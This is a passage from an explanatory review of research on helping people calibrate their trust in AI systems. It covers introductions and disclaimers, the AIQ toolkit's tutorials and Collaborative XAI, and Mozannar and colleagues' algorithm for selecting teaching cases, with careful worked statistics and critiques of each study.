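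This can lead users astray, because a few cases are weak evidence. Suppose developers test a system on 1,000 cases and it gets 780 right. If users then each see 15 similar cases, about one in eleven will see the system get nine or fewer right, purely by chance, and about one in eight will see it get at least 14 right. Someone who saw nine correct answers might conclude that the system is right 60% of the time, but pooling all the evidence gives

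$$\frac{780 + 9}{1000 + 15} \approx 0.78,$$

which is almost exactly the stated figure. Users have a better reason to go by their own experience when their cases differ from the test cases, for example at a hospital with a different scanner. An introduction can help with both problems if it describes what kinds of case the figure comes from and how many there were.

### A test of five introductions

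Ventura and colleagues ran the most direct test of what an introduction achieves. In October 2025 they recruited 418 people in the UK, roughly representative of the population by age, sex and region, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Each participant judged 15 predictions from an AI system that looks for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, in photographs of lesions. Each photograph came with a melanoma score, a reliability score showing how familiar the image was to the system, and a heat map of the areas that influenced the prediction.

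For every case, participants rated their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy, each from 0 to 100. The 10% of participants who best estimated the system's accuracy earned a £1.50 bonus. Everyone received the same general briefing, which included the system's overall accuracy, and then one of five introductions.

| Introduction | What it added | Average trust rating |
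|---|---|---|
| Low information | No examples | 67 |
| Positive examples | Two predictions with high confidence | 70 |
| Negative examples | Two predictions with low confidence | 71 |
| Full disclosure | One of each | 71 |
| Limitations | One of each, plus a demonstration that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph can change the prediction a lot | 73 |

The ratings in the table combine trust and trustworthiness. Seeing positive rather than negative examples made no reliable difference to people's trust or to how well it matched the system's performance. The only reliable difference in trust was between the first and last rows. Participants who were warned about the limitations trusted the predictions about six points more and also gave higher estimates of their accuracy. Their answers to check questions suggest that they had noticed the warning. Perhaps the demonstration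 made the developers seem thorough or honest, but the experiment did not test this.

In Ventura and colleagues' study, disclosing the system's limits had a small effect that depended on the measure. The researchers measured calibration by calculating how far each person's ratings were from six benchmarks, such as the system's accuracy on the 15 cases that person saw. The limitations group differed significantly from the low-information group on three of the six benchmarks for trust and on four for estimated accuracy. On a separate questionnaire about trust in the system as a whole, the differences disappeared once the researchers accounted for how trusting people had been at the start.

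The cases people saw and the introductions they read seem to have had similarly small effects on trust. Each person saw one of five sets of 15 cases. The sets explained 6.4% of the variation in trust ratings, and the introductions explained a further 5.4%. The gap was much larger for how well people's trust matched the benchmarks, where the sets explained about 31% of the variation and the introductions only about 3%. Some of that gap is probably arithmetic, because most of the benchmarks changed with the cases, so the trust ratings are a fairer comparison. If every participant rated every prediction at 70, someone whose system got 10 of 15 cases right (67%) would be 3 points off, and someone whose system got 13 right (87%) would be 17 points off. The sets would then explain all the variation in calibration without having affected anybody's trust.

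Participants' calibration also showed no sign of improving over the 15 cases. This is unsurprising because they did not find out which predictions were correct, and most could not have judged a skin lesion themselves. Practice cases with feedback might have produced a different result.

The study doesn't show how much a better introduction could help, because none of the five it tested described a failure pattern that users could recognise. The negative examples were low-confidence predictions rather than wrong ones, and participants couldn't tell whether a slight change in brightness had affected the photograph they were viewing. Ventura and colleagues also tested members of the public, not doctors, for only about half an hour. They collected ratings rather than decisions, so it is unknown whether any introduction would have led people to accept fewer wrong predictions. The three ratings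 were also highly correlated (0.87 to 0.93), so participants may not have distinguished trust from expected accuracy.

### General warnings

Many chatbots always display a notice that they can make mistakes. *Disclosures & Disclaimers* (Bo, Kumar et al., 2024) tested such warnings in a university database course, where 199 students completed an assignment with access to a tutor built on GPT-4, then a leading model. Students answered the first question alone and could then revise their answer with the tutor's help. The tutor was bad at this question. Revising lowered students' marks by an average of 0.10 out of 1, while their confidence rose by almost one point on a 7-point scale.

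About half of the students saw a reminder at the end of each of the tutor's replies to check its accuracy. These students lost 0.05 of a mark, and the others lost 0.14. Bo and colleagues recommend such reminders as an easy way to reduce over-reliance, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06), and they note that the effect may wear off.

They also showed some students either the tutor's full hidden instructions or a summary before they used it. Both covered the tutor's goals and restrictions but gave no accuracy figures. Students who read one of them expected the tutor to be more helpful than other students did, and their opinion of it fell further after use, by 1.28 points compared with 0.83 for the others. A statement of purpose can therefore raise expectations that the system does not meet. Afterwards, many students asked for figures on the tutor's accuracy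 and advice on how to phrase their questions.

A general warning is the same for every output, so it can lower trust in all of them but cannot show users which ones need more care. This may do harm if the system is usually more accurate than the user. In the earlier X-ray example, a clinician who always followed the system got 77 of 100 scans right, and one working alone got 70. If a general warning led the clinician to ignore the system on a random fifth of the scans, the total would fall to about 76. The warning would help only if it led the clinician to check outputs and catch errors, or if the clinician were already more accurate than the system.

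A clear statement of scope is more useful. The design guide *Set the right expectations*, from Google PAIR, recommends being open about both capabilities and limitations. Its example is an app that identifies over 400 plant types native to the United States and shows whether they are safe for adults, cats and dogs. Someone with a tropical houseplant can tell from this description that the plant may be outside the app's range, but a parent might not notice that the safety information doesn't cover children, so a limit that serious needs its own sentence.

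An introduction works well for explaining what the system is for, correcting a badly wrong first impression and giving users one or two pieces of advice that they can apply to what they see. The advice about grade groups is the best example so far, though the evidence that it improved decisions is only suggestive. Users who read about a weakness may not recognise it in a real case or remember it weeks later. Cai and colleagues therefore recommend building reminders into the work, so that users see the advice when they need it.

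## Tutorials and guided exploration in the AIQ toolkit

Users may remember a system's weaknesses better if they practise with its mistakes or find them themselves than if they only read about them. The Artificial Intelligence Quotient (AIQ) toolkit is a collection of materials based on this idea. Its main authors are Gary Klein, a psychologist who leads the AIQ team at the training company ShadowBox; Robert Hoffman of the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition in Florida; and Shane Mueller of Michigan Technological University. The toolkit grew out of their work for the Explainable AI programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency.

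### From explaining outputs to exploring failures

Hoffman, Jalaeian and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating machine-generated explanations*, describe a simple model of explanation from the early days of the DARPA programme. The system generates an explanation, and the user receives it, understands it and performs better. They call this "spoon feeding" and object that it leaves out the work users do to make sense of a system. Research on learning suggests that people remember material better when they think about its meaning, and understand complicated devices better when they try to explain them to themselves. But AI-generated explanations were often only clues, such as a heat map or a list of features, which did little to help users make sense of the system.

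Hoffman, Klein and colleagues (2021) report in *The Stakeholder Playbook for Explaining AI Systems* that some of the people they interviewed would rather play with a system than have it explained to them.

Examples of failure are especially useful in this approach because they can disprove a user's theory about the system. Someone who sees a program read ten handwritten zeros correctly may conclude that it can read any zero. Further successes will only strengthen that belief, but a single misread zero shows that it is false.

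The Self-Explaining Scorecard builds on these ideas, and developers use it to rate the explanations their system offers. It has seven levels above "no explanation": surface features, examples of success, examples of failure, the system's reasoning, diagnosis of failures, exploration by the user, and interactive adaptation. A system's score is the highest level that any part of its explanation reaches. An explanation that combines a heat map, successful cases and the system's decision logic therefore scores 4, even if users never see a failure. A plain list of failures, which scores 3, might well be more useful for calibrating trust. According to *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021), the order does not mean that a higher-level explanation will always work better than a lower one.

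Hoffman and colleagues used the Scorecard to rate systems described in recent papers and found that many still offered low-level explanations. Developers can learn from these ratings what kind of explanation is common, but not whether people make better decisions with a system that scores highly.

### What the toolkit contains

The list of tools has changed over time. ShadowBox's announcement, *AIQ* (2021), named the Cognitive Tutorial, the Scorecard and a set of scales for measuring how well a system explains itself. Later that year, *Non-algorithms for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2021) also described the Discovery Platform and Collaborative XAI. ShadowBox's toolkit page now offers the tutorial, the Scorecard and the Mental Model Matrix, the four-cell planning grid described earlier.

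| Tool | Made by | What people do with it | Main cost | Evidence from its makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Tutorial | ShadowBox and Mueller's group | Users study the system's behaviour and practise predicting it | Under six weeks to prepare one for a driving system | Four experiments with students |
| Collaborative XAI | Mueller's group | Users post, search and discuss observations | A website and users willing to write | Two experiments with students |
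| Discovery Platform | Mueller's group | Users look through a classifier's right and wrong answers | A collection of cases with known answers | Supplied cases for tutorial experiments, which did not test the platform itself |
| Self-Explaining Scorecard | Klein, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues | Developers rate their system's explanations | Developers' time | Ratings of published systems, not a test of users' decisions |
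| Mental Model Matrix | ShadowBox | A team fills in the grid | The team's time | No results on ShadowBox's page |

Mueller's group ran all six experiments in the table and recruited students at its own university. The results are encouraging, but they provide little evidence of how the tools would work for professionals or if another team used them.

### A tutorial for a self-driving system

ShadowBox describes the Cognitive Tutorial as something between an instruction manual and a training module. It collects what experienced users have learned, including the conditions in which the system stops working, common errors and ways around them. ShadowBox mentions using one for machine translation but gives no test results. Users of machine translation often know how to operate the software but not how or why it makes mistakes.

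Linja (2023), in *Explicit Rule Learning*, describes one version more fully, which combines a one-page "rule card" with practice questions. One of the tutorials covers Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that steers, brakes and accelerates but needs human supervision. Linja based it on 273 statements from drivers' social media posts, written in the first six weeks of a wider test release that began in October 2021. The most common complaints were odd use of lanes (71 statements) and unexpected stopping or slowing (43). Linja prioritized dangerous or common problems and chose four rules, two about lanes and two about overly timid driving.

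One rule says that on a residential road without painted lanes, the car will probably drive down the middle. A learner works through it as follows:

1. The learner reads the rule and a possible reason for it, which is that the car may be treating the edges of the road as the edges of its lane.
2. Pictures or videos show cases where the rule applies and cases where it does not. A yellow traffic light marks the risk as medium.
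3. The learner watches a video of 15 to 25 seconds. In one, the car is driving in the middle of a road when another car turns towards it. The video freezes, and the learner has to say what will happen next.
4. The learner finds out at once whether the answer was right and how the rule applied. After two practice questions on each of two rules, four more questions mix them, so the learner also has to decide which rule fits.

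Linja prepared this material in less than six weeks, without a Tesla or any access to the company's code or developers. The traffic light combines how often a problem occurs with how dangerous it is, so a driver can't tell whether yellow means a frequent nuisance or a rare emergency. Linja used the traffic light because the true failure rate was impossible to obtain. The rules describe the test version of late 2021, so they aren't suitable for supervising a current car.

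Forty-seven students with driving licences took part in the evaluation. Each learned two of the four rules, then watched 12 new videos, three for each rule, and wrote down what they thought the car would do. Their scores were 30% higher on the rules they had learned than on the others. This comparison can't support Linja's conclusion that the tutorial improved their overall understanding of the system, because a better overall understanding would also have raised scores on the other two rules and narrowed the gap. The result shows that the students learned particular rules and could recognise them in new videos, but not that they would take over from a real car in time.

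The students' average trust in the system fell by 12% over the study. Some had felt confident after the training and were surprised by questions about rules they had not learned, which may explain part of the fall. Linja suggests that seeing more successes might restore trust. But the study did not measure how well the car drives, so the students' trust may have become better or worse calibrated.

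### Which parts of the tutorial help

Linja's earlier experiments used a much simpler system, a program that reads handwritten digits. Students predicted how it would read each digit. This measured their error-prediction accuracy, which is how often a user correctly says in advance whether a system will succeed or fail. Half of the test digits were ones the program had misread, so guessing would give about 50% accuracy.

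In the first experiment, 58 students saw 40 examples, but no rules, for each pair of digits the program confused, such as 0 and 6. They predicted only 51% to 56% of the program's readings correctly, depending on the mix of right and wrong examples. Linja then searched the readings for visible patterns, checked about 20 of them on 200 digits each, and made rule cards for the eight strongest. The next three experiments, with 51, 45 and 46 students, compared several kinds of training.

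| Training | Second experiment | Third experiment | Fourth experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 73% | 74% |
| Examples without rules | 69% | 81% | Not tested |
| Rule card only | Not tested | Not tested | 85% |
| Practice with feedback only | 73% | 87% | 88% |
| Rule card and practice | 73% | 92% | 91% |

The full tutorial was clearly better than no training. It is less clear how much of its advantage over examples comes from the rules, because students who saw only examples had no practice with feedback. In the fourth experiment, the rule card without practice gave 85%, only four points more than examples had given in the third. The "practice only" group also learned the rules, since the feedback on each question explained which one applied.

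The high scores also depend on test cases that are clearer than most real ones. Before the third experiment, Linja removed digits that fitted more than one rule, and even students without training then improved from 65% to 73%.

The share of errors matters too. One card says that the program often misreads a zero as a six if the writer left the circle open. Of 100 open zeros, it misread 78, an error ratio (wrong cases divided by right ones) of 78/22, or about 3.5. But it also misread 40 of 100 closed zeros, although it was right on 89.2% of ordinary test digits, so these samples probably contained far more errors than usual. Suppose they came from a collection in which half the readings were wrong, and that zeros are normally as easy for the program as other digits. The error ratio for open zeros in ordinary use would then be

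$$\frac{78}{22} \times \frac{0.108}{0.892} \approx 0.43,$$

which means that the program would misread about 30% of them. A user who had learned to expect a mistake on every open zero would be wrong seven times out of ten. The card would still point to readings worth checking, but it should state the rate that users will meet in practice.

### Collaborative XAI

Tesla drivers were sharing failures online before Linja turned their posts into lessons. Collaborative XAI, described in *Investigating the Impact of Online Human Collaboration in Explanation of AI Systems* (Mamun, 2021), gives users of a system a website for doing this, similar to the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. A user who notices something chooses a topic, such as "What can't it do?", "How can it fool me?" or "Here's a trick I discovered", writes a post and adds keywords or a reference. Others comment on it, and later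 users search the posts when they have a question.

Mamun tested the site with a program that identified hand tools in photographs. The researchers had altered the pictures, for example by turning them into sketches or adding a frame of leaves. A group of participants looked through the results on another website, the AI Database Browser, which showed each picture with the program's labels, its confidence and whether it was right. They then posted what they had noticed. One wrote that the program tended to mistake tools for plants when the frame intruded on the picture, a pattern that other users can easily recognise.

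A shared collection is useful only if the posts are accurate. Mamun had two people check 79 statements from the site against the program's results. Both judged 66 correct and one incorrect, and at least one judged the other 12 partly correct. A separate group that studied the same pictures and kept its notes in a spreadsheet reported nearly the same findings. These contributors could see which labels were wrong, but users of a real system often can't.

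In the first experiment, 69 students answered ten multiple-choice questions about how the program would handle certain tools in certain conditions. Those who could search the posts got 65% right, and those who could only look through the pictures got 54%. Both groups took about the same time. The students with the posts said they had guessed on 14% of questions, compared with 5% in the other group, perhaps because the right post was hard to find. When they did use the posts, they were right 73% of the time. The 65% is a fairer measure of the site's value because users benefit only from answers they can find.

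In the second experiment, 43 students rated samples from both sources and found the posts more satisfying, sufficient, complete and trustworthy than the pictures. These ratings are opinions about the explanations and do not show that anyone's trust in the program became better calibrated. *Assessing Satisfaction in and Understanding of a Collaborative Explainable AI (Cxai) System* (Mamun, Alam and colleagues, 2022) reports the same two experiments, so it is not independent confirmation.

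Mamun made sure that both sources contained the answer to every question. On a new site, many searches would find nothing until someone had written the relevant posts.

### Whether users need to know how the system works

The toolkit's creators believe that materials like these can sometimes replace technical explanations. Mamun's results support this for failures that someone has already noticed. Two people sorted 95 statements from the posts by the question each answered. They agreed that 69 described what the program did and only nine explained why. Students who read this material still predicted the program's behaviour better than those who looked at its results for themselves.

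Linja's experiments are weaker evidence on this point because the cards include a possible reason for each failure, and nobody compared cards with and without the reasons. The reason on the Tesla card is also a guess, made without access to the car's software. A correct guess could help a driver foresee trouble on a road that no card mentions, such as one where snow covers the lane markings, but a wrong one may lead the driver to expect problems in the wrong places. So users can learn some of a system's limits without learning how it works, but these studies don't show whether they can anticipate a failure that nobody has described to them.

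### What free exploration misses

The Discovery Platform lets users look for patterns themselves, which may suit people who dislike being told what the patterns are. But users who explore freely will see few rare failures. If a failure affects a share $f$ of cases, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ random cases is $1-(1-f)^n$. A user who looks at 100 cases has an 18% chance of seeing a failure that affects one case in 500. They would need to look at about 1,500 cases for a 95% chance, and even then one example is rarely enough to reveal a pattern.

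Common failures can be hard to learn this way too. The students in Linja's first experiment who saw 40 misread digits of each kind were right only 56% of the time. Mamun's students had the results in front of them and still got nearly half of the questions wrong. People who were asked to write down what they found as they explored did much better, judging by the accuracy of their posts. A specific assignment may therefore be more useful than open-ended exploration.

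Developers can make rare failures easier to find by filling the collection with errors, as Linja did with the digits. They then have to tell users how common the errors really are, or users will trust the system too little.

Pooling what users see also helps. Fifty people who each look at 100 different cases will see the one-in-500 failure about ten times in total, and if they report it, somebody may notice what the cases have in common. But the number of reports is a poor measure of how often a failure happens. The Tesla collection contains only two reports of trouble with U-turns, which could mean that the car handled them well or that drivers seldom used it for them. Nobody counted the successful U-turns, so there is no way to calculate an error rate.

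And users can report only the failures they notice. A driver can see that the car is on the wrong side of the road, but someone who relies on machine translation because they can't read the original can't spot a fluent mistranslation. Someone who can check the answers has to find examples of errors like these first.

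## Teaching with selected cases

Someone who knows where a system fails can choose practice cases that show users its rare failures, so they don't have to look through thousands of outputs to find them. But each case takes time to work through, so a tutorial can include only a few.

### Earlier tutorials

The simplest kind of practice is to guess what the system will do and then find out. In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) tested this with a system called Vicki that answered questions about photographs. They hand-picked seven common questions, such as "Is it raining?" and "How many people are there?" Each of their 280 crowd workers received one question and 100 images. Some workers predicted whether Vicki would answer correctly, and others predicted its exact answer. Workers practiced on the first 50 images, with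 or without feedback after each prediction, and were tested on the last 50.

Workers who got no feedback correctly predicted whether Vicki would make an error 62.7% of the time, not much better than the 58.3% they would have scored by always predicting success. Feedback raised their accuracy by about 13 points. Among workers asked to predict Vicki's exact answer, it raised accuracy from 21% to 51%. Feedback helped a lot on questions like "Is it raining?", to which Vicki often answered "no" whatever the picture showed. But each worker practised on a single question, so the experiment shows only that 50 cases are enough to learn a system's tendencies on one narrow kind of task. Nobody could practise that much on every kind of question a system might receive. Vicki also used a model from 2016, with much cruder tendencies than today's systems.

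In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) used only ten cases. Their participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or written by people who had never stayed there. A simple model was right 86% of the time on this task. The researchers designed the tutorials to teach patterns the model had learned, such as that invented reviews tend to mention "Chicago" more often. Participants judged each tutorial case, then saw the true answer, the model's answer and the words that had influenced it most. Some participants got random cases, and others got cases that an algorithm had chosen to cover the most important words. Two other groups read a list of guidelines, and one of them also got selected cases.

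Afterwards, participants judged 20 new reviews without the model's help. Those who had taken a tutorial were right about 60% of the time, and selected cases worked no better than random ones. About 90% of those who got both guidelines and selected cases found the tutorial useful, a higher share than in any other group, but they did no better on the test.

The model in Lai and colleagues' study happened to be right on all ten tutorial cases, so participants saw none of its failures there and could not learn when to distrust it. The researchers concluded that tutorials should show a model's weaknesses as well as its strengths. They had also selected cases that revealed the most about the task. To calibrate trust, a teacher would instead select the cases that most help users choose between the system's answer and their own.

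### A model of the learner

*Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) presents an algorithm that selects cases this way. Some of the same researchers later designed IntegrAI, described above, to teach with written rules.

An algorithm can choose good cases only if it can predict what people will learn from them. Mozannar and colleagues drew on research suggesting that people often make difficult decisions by recalling similar experiences. In their model, a learner starts with a habit, such as using the AI whenever they feel unsure. Each teaching case then overrides the habit for new cases that resemble it closely enough. For a new case $z$, the learner's choice is

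$$r(z) = \begin{cases} \text{vote}(B(z)) & \text{if } B(z) \text{ is not empty} \\ g_0(z) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases} \qquad B(z) = \{\, i : K(z, z_i) > \gamma_i \,\}.$$

Here $r(z)$ is 1 if the learner uses the AI's answer and 0 if they use their own, and $g_0$ is the habit. $K$ measures how similar two cases are, for example by comparing their embeddings. $B(z)$ contains the remembered teaching cases that are near $z$. The threshold $\gamma_i$ sets a radius around teaching case $i$, within which the learner applies its lesson. If nearby remembered cases disagree, the learner takes a vote weighted by similarity.

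The algorithm also needs as input whether the AI or the user is less likely to be wrong on each case in the dataset, so developers need an estimate of how often the user errs on each kind of case. In the model, users are already competent and teaching affects only their decisions about when to use the AI, whereas Lai and colleagues were trying to make people better at the task itself.

### Choosing the cases

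The algorithm starts with no teaching cases. In each round, it tries every remaining case with every possible radius and adds the pair that would prevent the most errors, given the pairs already chosen. The method is called greedy because it takes the largest immediate gain and never revises an earlier choice.

A consistency condition like IntegrAI's limits the radius by requiring at least a share $\alpha$ of the cases within it to have the same best choice as the case at the centre. If $\alpha$ is 100%, the lesson is right for every case it covers.

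In a hypothetical example, a hospital has ten past scans and a clinician who always follows an AI system. Two scans count as similar if the patients are close in age. The AI's reading is better for the patients aged 1, 16, 40 and 78, and the clinician's own reading is better for the other six, so always following the AI causes six errors. With $\alpha$ at 100%, each lesson extends until just before the nearest patient with a different best choice. For the 9-year-old, the nearest such patient is the 16-year-old, so the lesson covers all patients less than seven years older or younger.

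| Teaching case | Patients with errors that the lesson covers | Errors prevented, round 1 | Errors prevented, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 6 | 6, 9 | 2 | 0 |
| Age 9 | 6, 9, 11, 14 | 4 | Already chosen |
| Age 11 | 9, 11, 14 | 3 | 0 |
| Age 14 | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Age 81 | 81 | 1 | 1 |
| Age 85 | 81, 85 | 2 | 2 |

The algorithm picks the 9-year-old first. The 11-year-old had the second-highest count in round 1, but teaching that case would now prevent no further errors, so the algorithm picks the 85-year-old next. Together, the two cases prevent all six errors. Choosing the two cases with the highest counts in round 1 would have taught the same lesson twice and nothing about older patients.

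If $\alpha$ were 80%, the lesson from the 9-year-old could extend to the 16-year-old, because the clinician would still be right to rely on their own reading for four of the five scans. This would cause an extra error here. But in messier data, perfectly consistent neighbourhoods may be so small that clinicians learn very little from each case. When Mozannar and colleagues dropped the consistency condition in simulations, the algorithm needed fewer cases to reach high accuracy.

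### What the guarantee covers

Greedy selection can miss the best possible set, but Mozannar and colleagues proved a limit on how much worse its choice can be. Let $L(\emptyset)$ be the number of errors that the user makes from habit alone, $L(D^*)$ the number after learning from the best possible set of $m$ cases, and $L(D_m)$ the number after learning from the $m$ cases that the algorithm picks. Then

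$$L(D_m) \le \left(1 - \frac{1}{e}\right) L(D^*) + \frac{1}{e}\, L(\emptyset).$$

Since $1 - 1/e$ is about 0.63, the algorithm's cases prevent at least 63% of the errors that the best set would prevent. If habit leads to 100 errors and the best nine cases would reduce them to 20, the algorithm's nine cases leave at most 49.

The proof relies on diminishing returns. In any round, adding all $m$ cases of the best set would close the whole remaining gap between the algorithm's result and the best one. At least one of those cases must close at least $1/m$ of the gap on its own, and the algorithm picks a case that does at least as well. After $m$ rounds, the remaining gap is at most $(1 - 1/m)^m$ of the original, which is less than $1/e$, or about 37%.

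This argument works only if $\alpha$ is 100%. At that level, overlapping lessons always agree, so a new case can't undo what the learner learned from an earlier one, and its benefit can only shrink as the set grows. With a lower $\alpha$, adding a case could make the learner's choices worse. The guarantee also assumes that people apply each lesson to exactly the intended neighbourhood, and it covers errors only on the dataset that supplied the cases, not on future cases.

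Mozannar and colleagues used simulated learners to check what happens when the algorithm has less information about the user. In the test below, the simulated people were usually more accurate than the AI but used it too often. They learned from 30 cases that the algorithm selected without the consistency condition.

| What the algorithm knew | Percentage points below the accuracy of perfect choices |
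|---|---|
| The user's habit and error rates | 6.4 |
| Error rates only | 6.9 |
| Both, but users applied lessons too widely or too narrowly | 9.7 |
| Habit only | 13.5 |
| Neither, and users applied lessons imprecisely | 15.1 |
| No teaching | 16.7 |

Knowing where the user makes mistakes mattered a lot, though the estimated error rates could be off by up to 25 percentage points without a noticeable loss. Knowing the user's habit made almost no difference.

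Careful selection also matters less when there is time for more cases. Another simulation modelled a person who could recognise six of ten kinds of object and guessed at the rest. Four selected cases raised accuracy from 91.0% to 96.3%, while four cases chosen only to represent the data well raised it to 94.6%. With 14 cases, both methods reached 96.5%.

### Four steps for each case

A real learner does not automatically know how widely a lesson applies, so the teaching has to convey its radius as well as the case. Mozannar and colleagues do this in four steps, which MIT News' *When should someone trust an AI assistant's predictions?* illustrates with a question about which of two plants is native to more continents.

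1. The user tries the case, either answering it or leaving it to the AI.
2. The user sees the correct answer, the AI's answer and which of the two choices was better.
3. The user sees two contrasting cases, one just inside the radius and one just outside it. The AI might be wrong on a question about fruit but right on one about geology.
4. The user writes down a lesson, such as that the AI is bad at questions about flowers, and can reread it later during the work.

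In the X-ray example, the contrasting cases for the 9-year-old would be the 14-year-old, for whom the clinician should still use their own reading, and the 16-year-old, for whom the system is better. Without these two cases, the clinician might reasonably conclude that the lesson applied only to young children, or to everyone under 20.

The version of step 3 that the researchers tested was partly technical. It used LIME, a technique for estimating which parts of an input most affected a prediction, to highlight influential words in the two contrasting cases and to list ten typical words for the neighbourhood.

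### The 2021 study

Mozannar and colleagues tested the method with 150 crowd workers, who answered questions about passages from Wikipedia. Workers could select an answer themselves or press a button to let the AI answer. To make the AI's help more attractive, the researchers removed from each passage a useful sentence that did not contain the answer.

The researchers first considered using a leading question-answering model, but when they analyzed its mistakes, they found only a few small groups. They therefore simulated an AI that was always right or always wrong on each of 11 topics, such as plants, politics and football. This consistency made the AI's errors much easier to learn than a real AI's, and it let the researchers check whether each written lesson was true.

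Fifty workers went through the four steps with nine teaching cases, each on a different topic, and then answered 15 test questions without feedback. The AI was right on seven of these and wrong on eight. Another 50 learned from cases that LIME had selected. They solved nine with highlighted words, feedback and a written lesson, then looked through nine more, but saw no contrasting cases. The last 50 had no teaching but, unlike the taught workers, could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it.

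The scores below measure how closely the words of an answer match the correct answer, with 100 for a perfect match. MIT News reports them as percentages of questions answered correctly, which is roughly accurate.

| | Four-step teaching | Teaching with LIME | No teaching, AI's answer visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 58.2 | 52.9 | 57.6 |
| Score when workers answered themselves | 67.6 | 56.9 | 57.6 |
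| Score when workers used the AI | 50.7 | 48.1 | 57.8 |
| Share of questions left to the AI | 55% | 45% | 49% |

Hussein Mozannar told MIT News that workers who were taught did as well as those who could see the AI's answer. This is encouraging, but the study had no group that was neither taught nor shown the answers, so the effect of the teaching itself is unknown. The teaching also doubled the session length, from about 10 minutes to 20.

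In the four-step group, 25 of 50 workers wrote accurate lessons, compared with 14 of 50 in the LIME group. Another 14 in the four-step group wrote lessons that were too broad, too narrow or about the wrong feature, such as the type of question instead of its topic, and the remaining 11 wrote something irrelevant. The two taught groups differed both in their cases and in whether they saw contrasts, so the study can't show which difference helped.

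Workers who wrote accurate lessons scored 62.8 overall, and the rest of the four-step group scored 53.5. Part of this gap may reflect care or reading skill, because careful or skilled readers probably write better lessons and also answer more questions correctly.

The study provides less evidence about the selection algorithm than about the four steps. The researchers ran the algorithm without any information about the workers' habits or error rates, although error rates had mattered in the simulations. When an AI's behavior is this regular, a teacher could probably do about as well as the algorithm by picking one case from each of nine topics.

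### Why taught users still used the AI when it was wrong

Someone who knew the AI's record on all 11 topics and acted on it would have scored 100 on the questions where they used the AI. Workers with accurate lessons scored only 53.4 on the questions where they used it, compared with about 47 for using it at random. Based on the published averages, these workers seem to have used the AI on about 61% of the questions it would get right and 47% of those it would get wrong, so their lessons had only a small effect on when they used it.

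These workers' lessons stayed on the screen throughout the test, so they had not simply forgotten them. Mozannar told MIT News that people didn't always follow their own rules, and the researchers did not know why. Workers may have had trouble telling which topic a question belonged to, for instance when a passage mentioned both a musician and a film. Pressing the button was also the quickest way to deal with a hard question. A worker who could not find the answer had little to lose by leaving the question to the AI, even on a topic where the AI was usually wrong.

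The nine cases also left out two of the 11 topics, so workers could only guess how good the AI was on those. When workers taught with the cases used the AI, they scored 43 on the two omitted topics and 51 on the others, but there were too few questions on the omitted topics for a reliable comparison.

The untaught workers' higher score of 57.8 when using the AI is partly due to the study's design. They could see the AI's answer, and Mozannar and colleagues suggest that some pressed the button to save effort because they already agreed with that answer, in which case the press is weak evidence of how much they trusted the AI.

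### Learning one's own error rate

Whether a user should follow the AI on a case depends on the user's error rate as well as the AI's. In the first section's X-ray example, suppose the clinician knows how accurate the system is on each group of patients but wrongly believes they read adult scans better than the system does. The clinician will read all 100 scans unaided and get 70 right, but following the system on the 60 adult scans would raise the total to 85.

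In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) studied this problem with 249 people who answered multiple-choice logic questions. Participants first answered alone, then saw an AI's advice and could change their answer. The AI was right on four of the six questions in each batch. After each batch, participants estimated how many questions they had got right.

In the first batch, participants who overestimated their score switched to the AI's answer 32% of the time when they disagreed with it, compared with 53% for those who judged their score correctly. Their final answers were right 45% of the time, compared with 61%. Part of this difference in accuracy arises because participants who happened to do badly were more likely to count as overestimating. A later dissertation, *Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration* (He, 2025), concludes that misjudging one's own competence can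 cause under-reliance, while misjudging the AI's can cause over-reliance.

Between the two batches, about half of the participants took a tutorial of four questions. They learned the correct answers and, if they had chosen wrongly, read an explanation of why their choice was wrong. The others answered the same four questions without feedback. Among the 87 people who had misjudged their first score and then took the tutorial, the average error in self-assessment fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. The effect on their decisions was mixed:

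| First self-assessment | Accuracy before the tutorial | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Too high (50 people) | 46% | 51% |
| Too low (37 people) | 73% | 55% |

Only the fall in the second row was statistically significant. He and colleagues suggest that people who had underestimated themselves became overconfident, or trusted the AI less after seeing its mistakes. The AI was wrong on two of the four tutorial questions but a third of the other questions, so the tutorial did make it look less accurate than it was.

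Chance may explain much of both changes. People who score unusually high or low on six questions tend to score closer to average on the next six, even without teaching in between, and self-assessments that were far off the first time tend to be closer the second time. The before-and-after comparison covers only people who took the tutorial, so it cannot separate these shifts from the effect of teaching. A fairer comparison, between everyone who took the tutorial and everyone who did not, showed no significant difference in accuracy on the second batch.

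He and colleagues recommend that tutorials show the strengths and weaknesses of both the user and the AI. A few practice cases can't reliably show the user's strengths and weaknesses. Someone who is right 60% of the time has a 48% chance of getting at least three of four questions right, and might conclude that their accuracy is 75% or more. Nine cases on nine topics are even less informative, since they give only one result per topic. A record of the user's past decisions would be a better source, if it shows which ones turned out to be right.

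## Teaching rules in plain words

Many users in the 2021 study could not write an accurate lesson from the cases they saw, but a developer who knows the failure patterns can write the lessons for them. *DISCERN* (Menon and Srivastava, 2024) found that people understood a text classifier's systematic errors better from written descriptions than from groups of examples, a relative improvement of over 25%.

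### Three experiments with behaviour descriptions

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested whether behaviour descriptions improve people's decisions. A description can help users work around a known failure that developers have not yet fixed. Fixing one failure in a modern model often causes others, and the data needed for the fix, such as recordings of varied accents, may be expensive or hard to get.

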